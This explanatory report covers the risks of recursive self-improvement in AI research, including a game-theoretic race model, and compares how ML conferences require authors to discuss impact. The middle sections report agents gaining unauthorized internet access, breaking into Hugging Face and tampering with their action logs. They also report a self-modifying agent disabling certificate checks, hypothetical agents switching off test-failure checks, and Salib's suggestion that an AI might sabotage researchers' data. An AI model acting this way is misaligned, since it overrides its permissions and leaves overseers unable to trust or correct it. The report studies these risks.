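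Outside computing, physical tests would delay these benefits. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a promising molecule can still need a decade of trials. By one estimate, a new drug costs $2.6 billion to bring to market, and the cost has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computer-aided design. Trials also need suitable volunteers, who will become harder to find if AI produces treatments tailored to ever smaller groups of patients.

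### Progress that outruns checking

AI could cause harm simply by improving faster than people can prepare. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a better model does more of the work on its successor, so the successor arrives sooner and people have less time to verify each model before it helps build the next. Suppose a thorough safety test takes three months. A company that produces a new model every six months can finish the test. If it produces one every six weeks, it must either use half-tested models or hold them back while its competitors go ahead.

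AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but, as Chan and colleagues observe, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Physical bottlenecks are therefore only partly reassuring, because they may delay the remedy more than the threat. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computer security, where both sides work in software. But even there, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one Anthropic project, faster than people could patch them.

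In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), this worry about falling behind came up 17 times, compared with six each for concentrated power and lost work. Only two participants dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though a larger group, mostly academics, worried little about the risks. The danger seems to have been limited so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

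### Loss of control

People could gradually lose control of AI. As AI does more of the research, fewer people read the code and the results, so they have fewer chances to notice a problem and may eventually lose the expertise to recognize one. Companies then have to rely on AI to supervise AI, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. At that stage, a system with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successor or escape its test environment. Some researchers are openly working toward less human involvement. Yang and colleagues envision people only starting the system, which then gathers its own data and evaluates and trains itself.

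A fault in a self-improving agent matters more when later versions inherit it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some practice tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for. In response, the self-modifying system HyperAgents added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which confirm that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean data.

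Containment has also failed. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI assigned roughly 1,200 agents to separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents were not improving themselves, so the incident is evidence only about containment. The worst outcome that Chan and colleagues consider, human extinction, would require far more capable systems and a long series of oversight failures.

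People disagree about safeguards partly because they imagine different outcomes. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. Suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks the participants had three levels of outcome in mind:

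- At the first level, AI becomes a much stronger version of today's systems but stays largely in the digital world.
- At the second, it acts directly in the physical world, for instance by running factories of robots, but people can still follow its reasoning.
- At the third, it understands the world in ways that people can't grasp, so they could not give it useful instructions even if it asked for them.

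Better computer security would help a great deal at the first level but hardly at all at the third. Conitzer doesn't know which level is most likely and suspects that few people have thought about it carefully. One popular proposal is to have AI take over AI safety research. Conitzer objects that building that system would be the last safety work people did, and doubts that they could do it well without knowing which outcome to prepare for.

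### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

The usual argument for loss of control assumes that a capable AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would have reason not to. If people can't be sure that a more capable AI will share their goals, an AI can't be sure that its successor will share its own. Copying the instructions it was trained on would not solve the problem, because training can produce goals that differ from those instructions. An AI that learned to value bending wire into paper clips might create a successor that values casting them, and the two would compete for metal.

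An AI's behavior would depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor (giving it the same goals). Salib considers all six orders.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI would do | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize risk, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor | Low |
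| Recognize risk, align, improve | Wait until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, recognize risk, align | Improve for a while, then wait | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize risk | Improve without a pause | High |
| Align, recognize risk, improve | Improve as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize risk | Improve as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that abilities will probably arrive in order of difficulty. Most people can understand the risk, a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore learn to recognize the risk first and to align a successor last, and would put off improving itself in the meantime. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon too. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the choice is up to AI.

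That last condition limits how far the argument applies to current research. Today people decide to improve AI, and agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine modify themselves because they are programmed to. Salib sets aside systems that people use as tools for improving AI. An AI that did resist might also be dangerous. Salib suggests that it could corrupt researchers' data or put bugs in their code to slow them down, and people would then already have lost some control over it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement is every capable system's natural goal, but it gives little reassurance while developers are choosing to pursue it.

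### Misuse

Self-improvement works best where a machine can check the result, so some kinds of misuse are more likely than others. A program can check within seconds whether an agent has broken into a test computer. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower and more expensive. A self-improvement loop aimed at hacking therefore seems a more immediate danger than one aimed at biological weapons, though more capable general models could help with both.

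Lack of computing power limits what individuals can do. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then to improve it. The AI did both without further help, but the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it. Governments and large companies are less limited by computing power. Favaro and Clark warn that highly automated organizations could monitor whole populations or tailor manipulation to each individual on a scale no human team could match.

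### Concentrated power and wealth

A company that uses its best model to build the next one has an advantage that outsiders can't buy, and a short lead matters more as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the leaders would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

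Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmaneuver everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expect this might attack first. Inside a country, leaders who can automate government work need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. However, rivals can often copy an advance, which makes power harder to concentrate.

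In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that if a leading company believes in slowing down, it should bar itself from using its top model for frontier research and give everyone else access. Howard himself favors opening up self-improvement as widely as possible. This would reduce the concentration of power but would also give more people the means to misuse the technology.

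### Lost work

AI research is skilled work, and systems that can do it could probably do many other jobs. Favaro and Clark say that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that in a more automated future it might do the work of 10,000 or more. If employers need fewer people for the same output, some workers lose their jobs, wages may fall, and more of the income goes to those who own the systems. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests how a manager might one day weigh agents against staff.

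Making work cheaper can also lead people to do more of it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years, and the company might never have assigned anyone to the job. OpenAI recorded 77% more work on safety and alignment between January and September, partly because it hired people. But growing companies are a poor guide to the whole economy, and Favaro and Clark admit they can't predict what happens if human labor stops being competitive.

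### A race between developers

Competition makes all of these harms more likely, because a developer that pauses to check its systems may fall behind one that doesn't. Conitzer models the choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI, which gives that player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage r to both players. In the first version of the game the risks add up, so if both players start, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

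Racing changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so it is the better choice whenever r is below 1. If both race, each player's result changes by 1 − 2r, so they do better than if both abstain only when r is below 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by racing but both end up worse off than if neither had. When r is above 1, racing hurts even the player who does it, so both should abstain.

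In the second version, two projects are no more dangerous than one, because RSI is either disastrous no matter who starts it or safe. Two racers therefore get 1 − r each. If r is below 1, both race and both gain. If r is above 1, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so both racing and both abstaining are equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. The table gives one player's result in each case.

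| Risk | Both race | Races alone | Abstains while the other races | Neither races | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both race and gain |
| r = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| r = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Both abstain |
| r = 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Two equilibria |

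Developers often justify going ahead by saying that someone else will do it anyway. If the risks add up and r is above 1, this is a bad argument, because a second project does its own developer more harm than good. If the risks don't add up, the argument is correct as long as the rival will race. But the rival can reason the same way, and then both race and get −1/2 when they could have had 0. Conitzer compares them to neighbors in a duplex that may be highly flammable, who started lighting candles when the candles were small and keep doing it because each expects the other to.

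The argument also requires more certainty that the rival will race as the danger grows. If the rival races with probability p, a player who abstains can expect −pr and one who races gets 1 − r, so racing is better only if p is greater than 1 − 1/r. That threshold is one third when r is 3/2 and 90% when r is 10. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second project adds a fraction k of the first one's risk, joining a race already under way changes a player's result by 1 − kr. A developer who makes this argument therefore needs to estimate how much danger its own project would add.

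The model leaves out differences between real developers, who have different amounts to gain and disagree about r. A developer that believes r is 1/4 will race whatever its rivals do, and by its own estimate that will be the best choice. RSI may also have no single starting point, though Conitzer suggests that developers could create one by agreeing on a clear line.

Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of a pause, and they expect Anthropic would join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They think a company that paused alone would mostly change who leads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, while METR was finding that the company's own pace had doubled. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, and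 President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

Verification would be difficult because, as Favaro and Clark note, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. How important it is depends on the game the developers are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every developer gains by secretly breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs inspections that can catch cheating. If the danger is shared and r is above 1, a developer gains nothing by breaking an agreement that the others keep, so inspections serve mainly to reassure each developer that the others have stopped.

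## What do machine learning conferences require authors to say about impact?

Most researchers who submit a paper on a self-improving agent have to address its possible harms, but how much they must write depends on the conference. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires an impact statement and NeurIPS requires a checklist answer, while the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) largely leaves the matter to authors. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML lists loss of control or AI-driven AI research among the harms that authors should consider.

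### How the requirement developed

In a 2018 blog post, *It's Time to Do Something*, the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues argued that researchers could no longer assume their work would do more good than harm. They wanted peer reviewers to demand that authors discuss negative effects as well as benefits. The ethics guidelines of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) still quote the post.

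In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring papers to include a broader impact statement, but authors who thought such a statement did not apply to their work could write that instead. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

The separate statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The organizers replaced the statement with a question on a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. Authors could now discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement. The organizers raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impact first, but authors could still fill it with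 more results.

ICML moved in the opposite direction. In 2023, it gave authors guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist, including a question about negative impacts. By 2026, it required a separate impact statement, but it also supplied a template sentence that many authors can use instead of writing their own.

### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

NeurIPS does not require a section on broader impact. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook lets authors discuss negative impacts wherever they like, as long as the main text stays within nine pages, so a paragraph about harm in the main text leaves less room for the results. Authors may use the supplemental material "if appropriate," but reviewers do not have to read it.

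The checklist is mandatory, and the organizers reject without review any paper that leaves it out. In item 10 of the paper template, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors choose one of three answers and add a justification of one or two sentences:

- "Yes" means that the paper discusses them, and the justification gives the section.
- "No" means that the paper does not discuss them, and the authors should explain why.
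- "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact, and the authors should explain that too.

Answering "No" or "N/A" is not normally a reason for rejection, but NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper, so anyone can read a weak explanation. The template requires a justification, while a copy of NeurIPS's online checklist guide from April 2026 describes it as optional. Authors who follow the template will satisfy both.

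Many papers are foundational, meaning that they are not tied to a particular application. NeurIPS says authors of such papers should point out a harmful application if there is a "direct path" to it from their work. According to the template, authors who improve the quality of image or video generators could reasonably mention deepfakes, but those who present a general algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it could help someone train a deepfake model faster.

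NeurIPS does not define "direct," and whether the path from self-improvement research to harm counts as direct depends on the harm. An agent that repairs software already reads code and looks for faults, so someone who wanted it to find faults to exploit might need only to give it a new goal and a new evaluator, a much shorter path than the one to loss of control.

The training-algorithm example exempts a method that contributes to harm only by making it happen sooner. Speed is the main worry about AI-driven AI research, so researchers who propose a self-improvement method could apply the test correctly and still leave out the most widely discussed risk of their field.

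The earlier NeurIPS (2022) checklist guidelines discouraged this reading a little more, with a reminder that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts." The 2026 template keeps the rule about direct paths but drops the reminder.

### What ICML requires in 2026

ICML requires a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The statement goes in its own section at the end of the paper and does not count toward the eight-page limit. ICML exempts position papers, which argue for a view about the field, because it expects the paper itself to explain the impact.

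The template statement gives the work's goal as "to advance the field of machine learning" and acknowledges many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." Authors may copy it word for word when the consequences of their work are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning.

That condition depends on whether the consequences are familiar, but familiar consequences can still be serious. A method that makes models generally more capable will help criminals as well as scientists, and the template sentence arguably covers both uses. ICML encourages authors to consider whether to write more, and warns that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review.

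Of the two largest conferences, ICML requires authors to include an impact statement but lets them use its template sentence without giving reasons, while NeurIPS lets authors leave out the discussion but expects them to explain why.

ICML's *Research Ethics* contains a second exemption. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, and must discuss them thoughtfully. But they need not "comprehensively" address risks outside the reasonable scope of the research, particularly those that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways."

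This exemption is narrower than it may appear. If an agent disables its own logging during an experiment, the risk that it will do so again is foreseeable and not speculative. A risk that other researchers have described in print is also hard to call unforeseeable, though it may still be speculative. Authors who do not have to address a risk comprehensively can still mention it in a sentence.

### ICLR, the ACL venues and TMLR

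ICLR recommends an ethics statement but does not require one. For papers submitted in September 2026, it encourages authors who think their work raises ethical questions to add a statement of up to one page, which does not count toward the page limit. Possible topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications." All authors must read the ICLR Code of Ethics and acknowledge it during submission, even if they omit the statement.

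The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. The organizers ask every author on the submission form whether the paper discusses potential risks. Authors must give a section number if they answer "Yes" and a justification if they answer "No". The organizers reject a submission without review if it systematically leaves out both.

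The ACL guidance for foundational work is broader than the NeurIPS test but less demanding. It encourages authors to discuss risks if they see "a path" to an application, even an indirect one. Authors cannot treat approval from a research-ethics board as a substitute for discussing societal impact. They can put this discussion in an optional ethics section, which ACL Rolling Review does not count toward the page limit.

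TMLR requires a broader impact statement only if the work carries "a significant risk of harm." When it does, authors must describe possible good and bad effects concretely and discuss ways to reduce the risk. Under the journal's ethics guidelines, authors should also discuss potential harms whenever they are relevant, "while avoiding excessive speculation." An author who reads only the submission instructions could easily miss this wider expectation.

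| Venue | What authors must provide | Does the discussion take up limited space? | When authors can write little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist answer and a short justification | Yes, if it is in the main text | When they explain why |
| ICML | An impact statement | No | When the template sentence applies |
| ICLR | An acknowledgment of the Code of Ethics | No, up to one page | When they see no ethical issue |
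| ACL venues | A checklist answer about risks | No, if it is in the ethics section | When they justify leaving it out |
| TMLR | A statement, if the risk of harm is significant | No, because papers may be any length | When the risk is not significant |

### Who checks the answers

At NeurIPS and ICML, any reviewer, or the area chair who oversees a paper's reviews, can flag the paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and may suggest changes, but they cannot reject the paper. Only the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a good paper on purely ethical grounds, and both conferences reserve this for extreme cases. According to the NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers (2026), authors in past cases at the conference received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

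Such rejections are rare. In the 2020 trial of the process, 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers, and the conference rejected four. In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, as Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

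*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes four datasets papers with problems severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The following year, reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023).

A flag could still hurt a paper's chances in other ways. In 2021 the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flags may not have caused the difference, because some reviewers flagged papers they simply disliked.

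Whether a paper gets flagged also depends heavily on who reads it. In a 2021 experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only three in common. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the committees did better than chance but still disagreed about most of the papers that either one flagged.

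When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they also disagreed about whether it raised an ethical issue in about 26% of cases, and both found no issue in about 35%.

Reviewers also miss papers they should flag. In 2021 and 2022, the organizers found some by searching submissions for topics that had caused trouble before, such as surveillance and facial recognition. This kind of search works for familiar problems but would probably miss a paper about an agent that rewrites its own code.

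Ordinary reviewers may have more influence than ethics reviewers because their scores affect every paper. ICML asks them whether the authors have adequately discussed potential negative societal impact. At both conferences, the two highest scores on the review form require that a paper have no unaddressed ethical considerations, and the form lists incompletely addressed ones as a possible reason to reject. Reviewers should also reward authors for being open about harm.

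A stricter note in the NeurIPS handbook lists a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method" as an example of a clear ethical concern. Dual-use research can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. Reviewers should report a paper with this omission directly to the area chair, and the conference may then ask for a revision or reject the paper. Authors can therefore usually answer "No" on the checklist safely, unless a reviewer thinks the method has an obvious harmful use.

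### Which harms do the rules name?

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics lists eight areas of particular concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. The checklist gives its own examples, such as disinformation, fake profiles, unfair decisions and violations of privacy. It also asks authors to consider what could happen when the technology works as intended, when it gives incorrect results, and when somebody misuses it.

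The table below compares these lists with the failures and social risks of self-improving agents.

| Possible harm | Named by NeurIPS? | Closest existing category |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes insecure code | Yes | Security vulnerabilities |
| Someone directs an agent toward hacking or fraud | Yes | Malicious use, deception |
| An agent raises its score without doing the work | No | Harm from incorrect results |
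| An agent loses safety training as it improves | No | Side effects, serious accidents |
| People can no longer correct an AI system | No | Side effects that injure people |
| AI research outruns safety testing | No | None |
| A few companies or leaders gain too much power | No | Human rights, in part |
| Workers lose their jobs to AI | No | None at NeurIPS |

The list does not name loss of control, though authors could discuss some of its consequences under safety. The safety entry covers foreseeable situations in which people can use a technology to harm, injure or kill others, including through side effects. An agent that gradually becomes harder to correct may injure nobody for a long time, so authors might reasonably conclude that the entry does not apply.

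AI-driven AI research fits the checklist even less well, because the checklist concerns the effects of one paper. TMLR's ethics guidelines acknowledge that real-world impact often emerges from the combined progress of many papers and is hard to attribute to any one of them, but they don't explain how to divide the responsibility.

TMLR includes harm to people's livelihoods through automation, which NeurIPS does not, but neither names loss of control. ICML's named flag categories cover bias, harmful applications, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance and research integrity. Its review form also has an "Other" box, which a reviewer could use for a paper on recursive self-improvement.

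The checklist comes closest to self-improvement in its suggestions for reducing harm, which include "mechanisms to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time." This suggestion suits a self-improving agent very well, but authors would probably find it only after identifying a harm to reduce, and none of the listed examples would lead them to the harms of self-improvement.

The NeurIPS Code's rules on harm during the research itself cover human participants and data, but do not mention experimental agents that reach outside computers. The Code does prohibit work that builds on illegal activity, but nothing in it prompts researchers who test agents in a sealed environment to describe how that environment is sealed.

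These lists are not meant to be complete, and TMLR calls its own non-exhaustive. No venue stops authors from discussing a harm that its list omits. The omissions matter mainly for authors who use the lists as prompts and for reviewers who need a category before they flag a paper.

### One paper at five venues

Suppose a university team builds a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Over 60 versions, its success rate on software repairs rises from 25% to 40%. Two versions switch off a check that records failed tests, and the team notices and discards them. All experiments run in isolated containers with no internet access. The team uses a company's language model and plans to publish the scaffold's code.

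At NeurIPS, the team should not answer "N/A" to item 10, because that would mean claiming that an agent able to repair software has no societal impact. The team could answer "No" and explain that the work is foundational. Reviewers would probably accept this, but one might object that the same agent could look for vulnerabilities to exploit. Answering "Yes" would be safer, with a paragraph covering that misuse and the two versions that switched off the check. Under the direct-path test, the team could leave out loss of control and the speed of AI research.

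The team must also answer item 11, on safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It is releasing only a scaffold, so it could answer "N/A." That answer would follow the wording but would not serve much of the item's purpose, since the scaffold is what lets the model act and modify itself. The team could withhold some code if it thought releasing it was too risky. NeurIPS does not reject papers simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, but it requires some reasonable way to reproduce the results.

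ICML would accept the paper for review if the team used the template sentence, but the sentence fits this paper poorly. An agent that disables its own checks is a risk directly associated with the proposed method, and the team has seen it happen. Under ICML's rules, the team should therefore discuss that behavior, and the rules encourage suggesting a remedy, such as keeping the test records where the agent cannot edit them. The exemption for speculative risks would still at least partly cover a possible intelligence explosion.

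If the team saw no ethical issue, ICLR would let it submit without an ethics statement. Reviewers could disagree in their reviews, which ICLR publishes, and anyone with an account could disagree in a comment on the paper. The team could then add a statement, since authors may revise their papers during the public discussion.

For an ACL venue, the team would answer the question about risks by giving the number of the section that discusses them or explaining why the paper has no such section. The optional ethics section doesn't count toward the page limit, so a few sentences there would be easier to defend than a "No." Following the guidance, the team would also explain how it intends people to use the system and how to protect it against misuse.

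At TMLR, the team would first have to decide whether its work carries a significant risk of harm. An agent that completes 40% of repairs in a sealed container may not carry such a risk, but the same scaffold with a much stronger model might. The guidelines do not specify whether to assess the current agent or the stronger version. TMLR has an open-ended period for revisions, so the team could add more discussion before the final decision if a reviewer wanted it.

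The method could become public before any of these reviews took place. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and TMLR all let authors post a paper online before or during review, and the team could publish its code at the same time. By the time an ethics reviewer recommended safeguards, other people might already be using the scaffold. If the team posted the paper without submitting it anywhere, it would not have to answer any venue's questions about impact.

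## What do authors write when they are asked about impact?

Most authors who have to write an impact statement write a short paragraph about familiar concerns, such as bias and privacy, and tend to discuss benefits more than harms. Many more authors skip the subject when a conference makes it easy to do so. The fullest evidence comes from the statements that NeurIPS required in 2020, before the current wave of self-improving agents, so it shows how researchers respond to questions about impact but not what they think about this field.

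### The statements from NeurIPS 2020

*AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst and colleagues, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable." The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

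About 10% of the statements were opt-outs, in which the authors wrote only that broader impacts did not apply or needed no discussion. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, but 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS let theorists opt out, so three quarters of them wrote more than was required. The rate varied less by employer than by subject. It was 11% for purely academic papers and 7% for purely industrial ones, though the industrial figure is based on only eight opt-outs.

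To find the opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt, and read the other 361. They found 74 ambiguous. Some authors wrote that a statement did not apply and then named practical uses, while others said their method carried risk without explaining the risk. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs, for a total of 185. The opt-out rate would have been 7.4% if they had counted none of the 74 and 11.3% if they had counted all of them, so these judgments have little effect on the result.

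The 60-word cutoff is a bigger weakness. An author can spend 80 words explaining that a theorem has no consequences for anybody, and this method would count that as engagement. The 90% who "opted in" therefore include some who engaged very little. Some also wrote their statements late. According to the program chairs, about 9% of submissions had no impact section, and accepted papers needed one before publication.

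The researchers also counted words to see whether authors favored good news. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times.

These counts are a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge. An author who writes that a method could help doctors find tumors earlier describes a benefit without using any word for "positive," while one who mentions false positives uses the word for an error. The instructions also asked for both positive and negative outcomes, so anyone who repeated them raised both counts. The totals suggest that authors wrote more about benefits than harms, but they don't reliably measure the difference.

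### Which impacts authors discussed

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analyzed 300 broader impact statements from 2020, taken in random order. Nanayakkara sorted passages into themes, reviewed them with the other two at regular meetings, and stopped when further statements added little. The table gives the share of statements that mentioned each kind of impact.

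| Kind of impact | Share of statements | What authors wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Faster training, lower costs |
| Bias | 24% | Unfair decisions, unrepresentative data |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Resistance to attack, fewer errors |
| Privacy | 19% | Protection of personal data, surveillance |
| Generalizability | 15% | Methods that work in more settings |
| Accuracy | 13% | Better predictions |
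| Interpretability | 10% | Models that people can understand |
| Environment | 10% | Energy use, climate models |
| Labor | 6% | Lost jobs, higher productivity |
| Media | 6% | Fake news, deepfakes |
| Democratization | 6% | Wider access to technology |

With a sample this size, a figure like the 24% for bias has a margin of error of about four or five percentage points, even if everyone agrees on how to classify each passage.

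Several of the most common entries are technical virtues such as efficiency, which authors often treated as good in itself without connecting it to any effect on people. But in research on self-improvement, speed is a large part of the worry, so an author who lists faster progress only as a benefit may have named the main risk without noticing it. Loss of control and AI-driven AI research are not among the eleven categories. This is unsurprising for 2020, but authors who borrow from old statements will find little help with these risks.

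Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some statements mentioned no negative consequences, while others described benefits at length and ended with one sentence about misuse. They did not count these patterns, so their study doesn't show how common one-sided statements were. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% discussed timing, usually no more precisely than "immediate" or "long-term." In 24%, authors indicated who should deal with possible harms, for example other researchers, companies or policymakers.

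### How much effort authors made

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people, 37 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. Most of the submitters finished their statements in under two hours, and nearly half in under one. About 84% wrote them without help from outside the team.

Authors had little reason to put more work into their statements. Over 75% of respondents believed that the statement played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. When asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of good statements. Respondents were divided on whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, with 44% in favor and 56% against.

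Some respondents valued writing the statements because it made them think about consequences. Others were scornful, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma" once authors could draw on those from earlier years. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, email lists and chat groups, which probably attracted people with strong opinions, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

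### What has happened since 2020

Nobody can yet say whether that prediction came true at the two largest conferences, because there appears to be no published count of how often ICML authors use the template sentence or of how NeurIPS authors answer the impact question on the checklist. The ICML count would be fairly easy to produce, since the template has fixed wording and a program could search the published papers for it.

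*Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, a bachelor's thesis by Lupșa (2025), examined 49 highly cited papers published at NeurIPS since 2020. A large majority had a section on broader impact, although only about 28% dated from the year when NeurIPS required one, so some authors clearly included it without being required to. But highly cited papers often attract more scrutiny, so the practice may be much less common among less cited papers.

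Papers can answer the same checklist question about societal impact quite differently. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on getting better answers from language models, answers "N/A" and explains that the research is foundational and introduces no deployed system. "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact, which this explanation does not support. *ECHO-2* (2026), which presents a system for cheaper reinforcement learning, answers "No" because it has no impact section. Its justification still mentions "risks from cheaper training of stronger models," a relevant risk that readers will miss if they skip the checklist. Two papers can't show which kind of answer is more common.

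Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the public checklists of all 3,214 papers in the main and Findings tracks of EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. For about 53% of main-track papers, the authors answered "No" or "N/A" when asked whether they had discussed any potential risks of their work.

Jinnath and Zhao go too far in describing these authors as dismissing the risks. Answering "No" means that the paper does not discuss risks, and its authors may still believe that there are some. Jinnath and Zhao report 223 "No" answers. If that count covers all 1,809 main-track papers, it is only about 12%, and most of the 53% must have chosen "N/A," the only answer that needs no explanation.

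Authors who answered "No" often explained little. Of those who answered "No" to the risk question, 17% left the explanation blank. Across the whole checklist, 45% of the explanations required for a "No" were blank or had at most ten words. Length is a poor test of care here too, because "We did not use human annotators" is a complete answer. Inconsistent answers are a better sign of carelessness. In 281 main-track checklists, authors answered "No" to a general question and then "Yes" to one that depended on it.

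A "Yes" can be just as uninformative. Some authors justified theirs by citing the limitations section, which covered only technical weaknesses. Authors may also have a reason to prefer "Yes." In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson and colleagues studied 10,405 submissions that used an earlier checklist and found that papers with more "Yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may earn more "Yes" answers, but an author who sees the pattern could easily conclude that answering "Yes" improves the chance of acceptance. Some authors gave the same answer to every question.

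### How the wording shapes the answers

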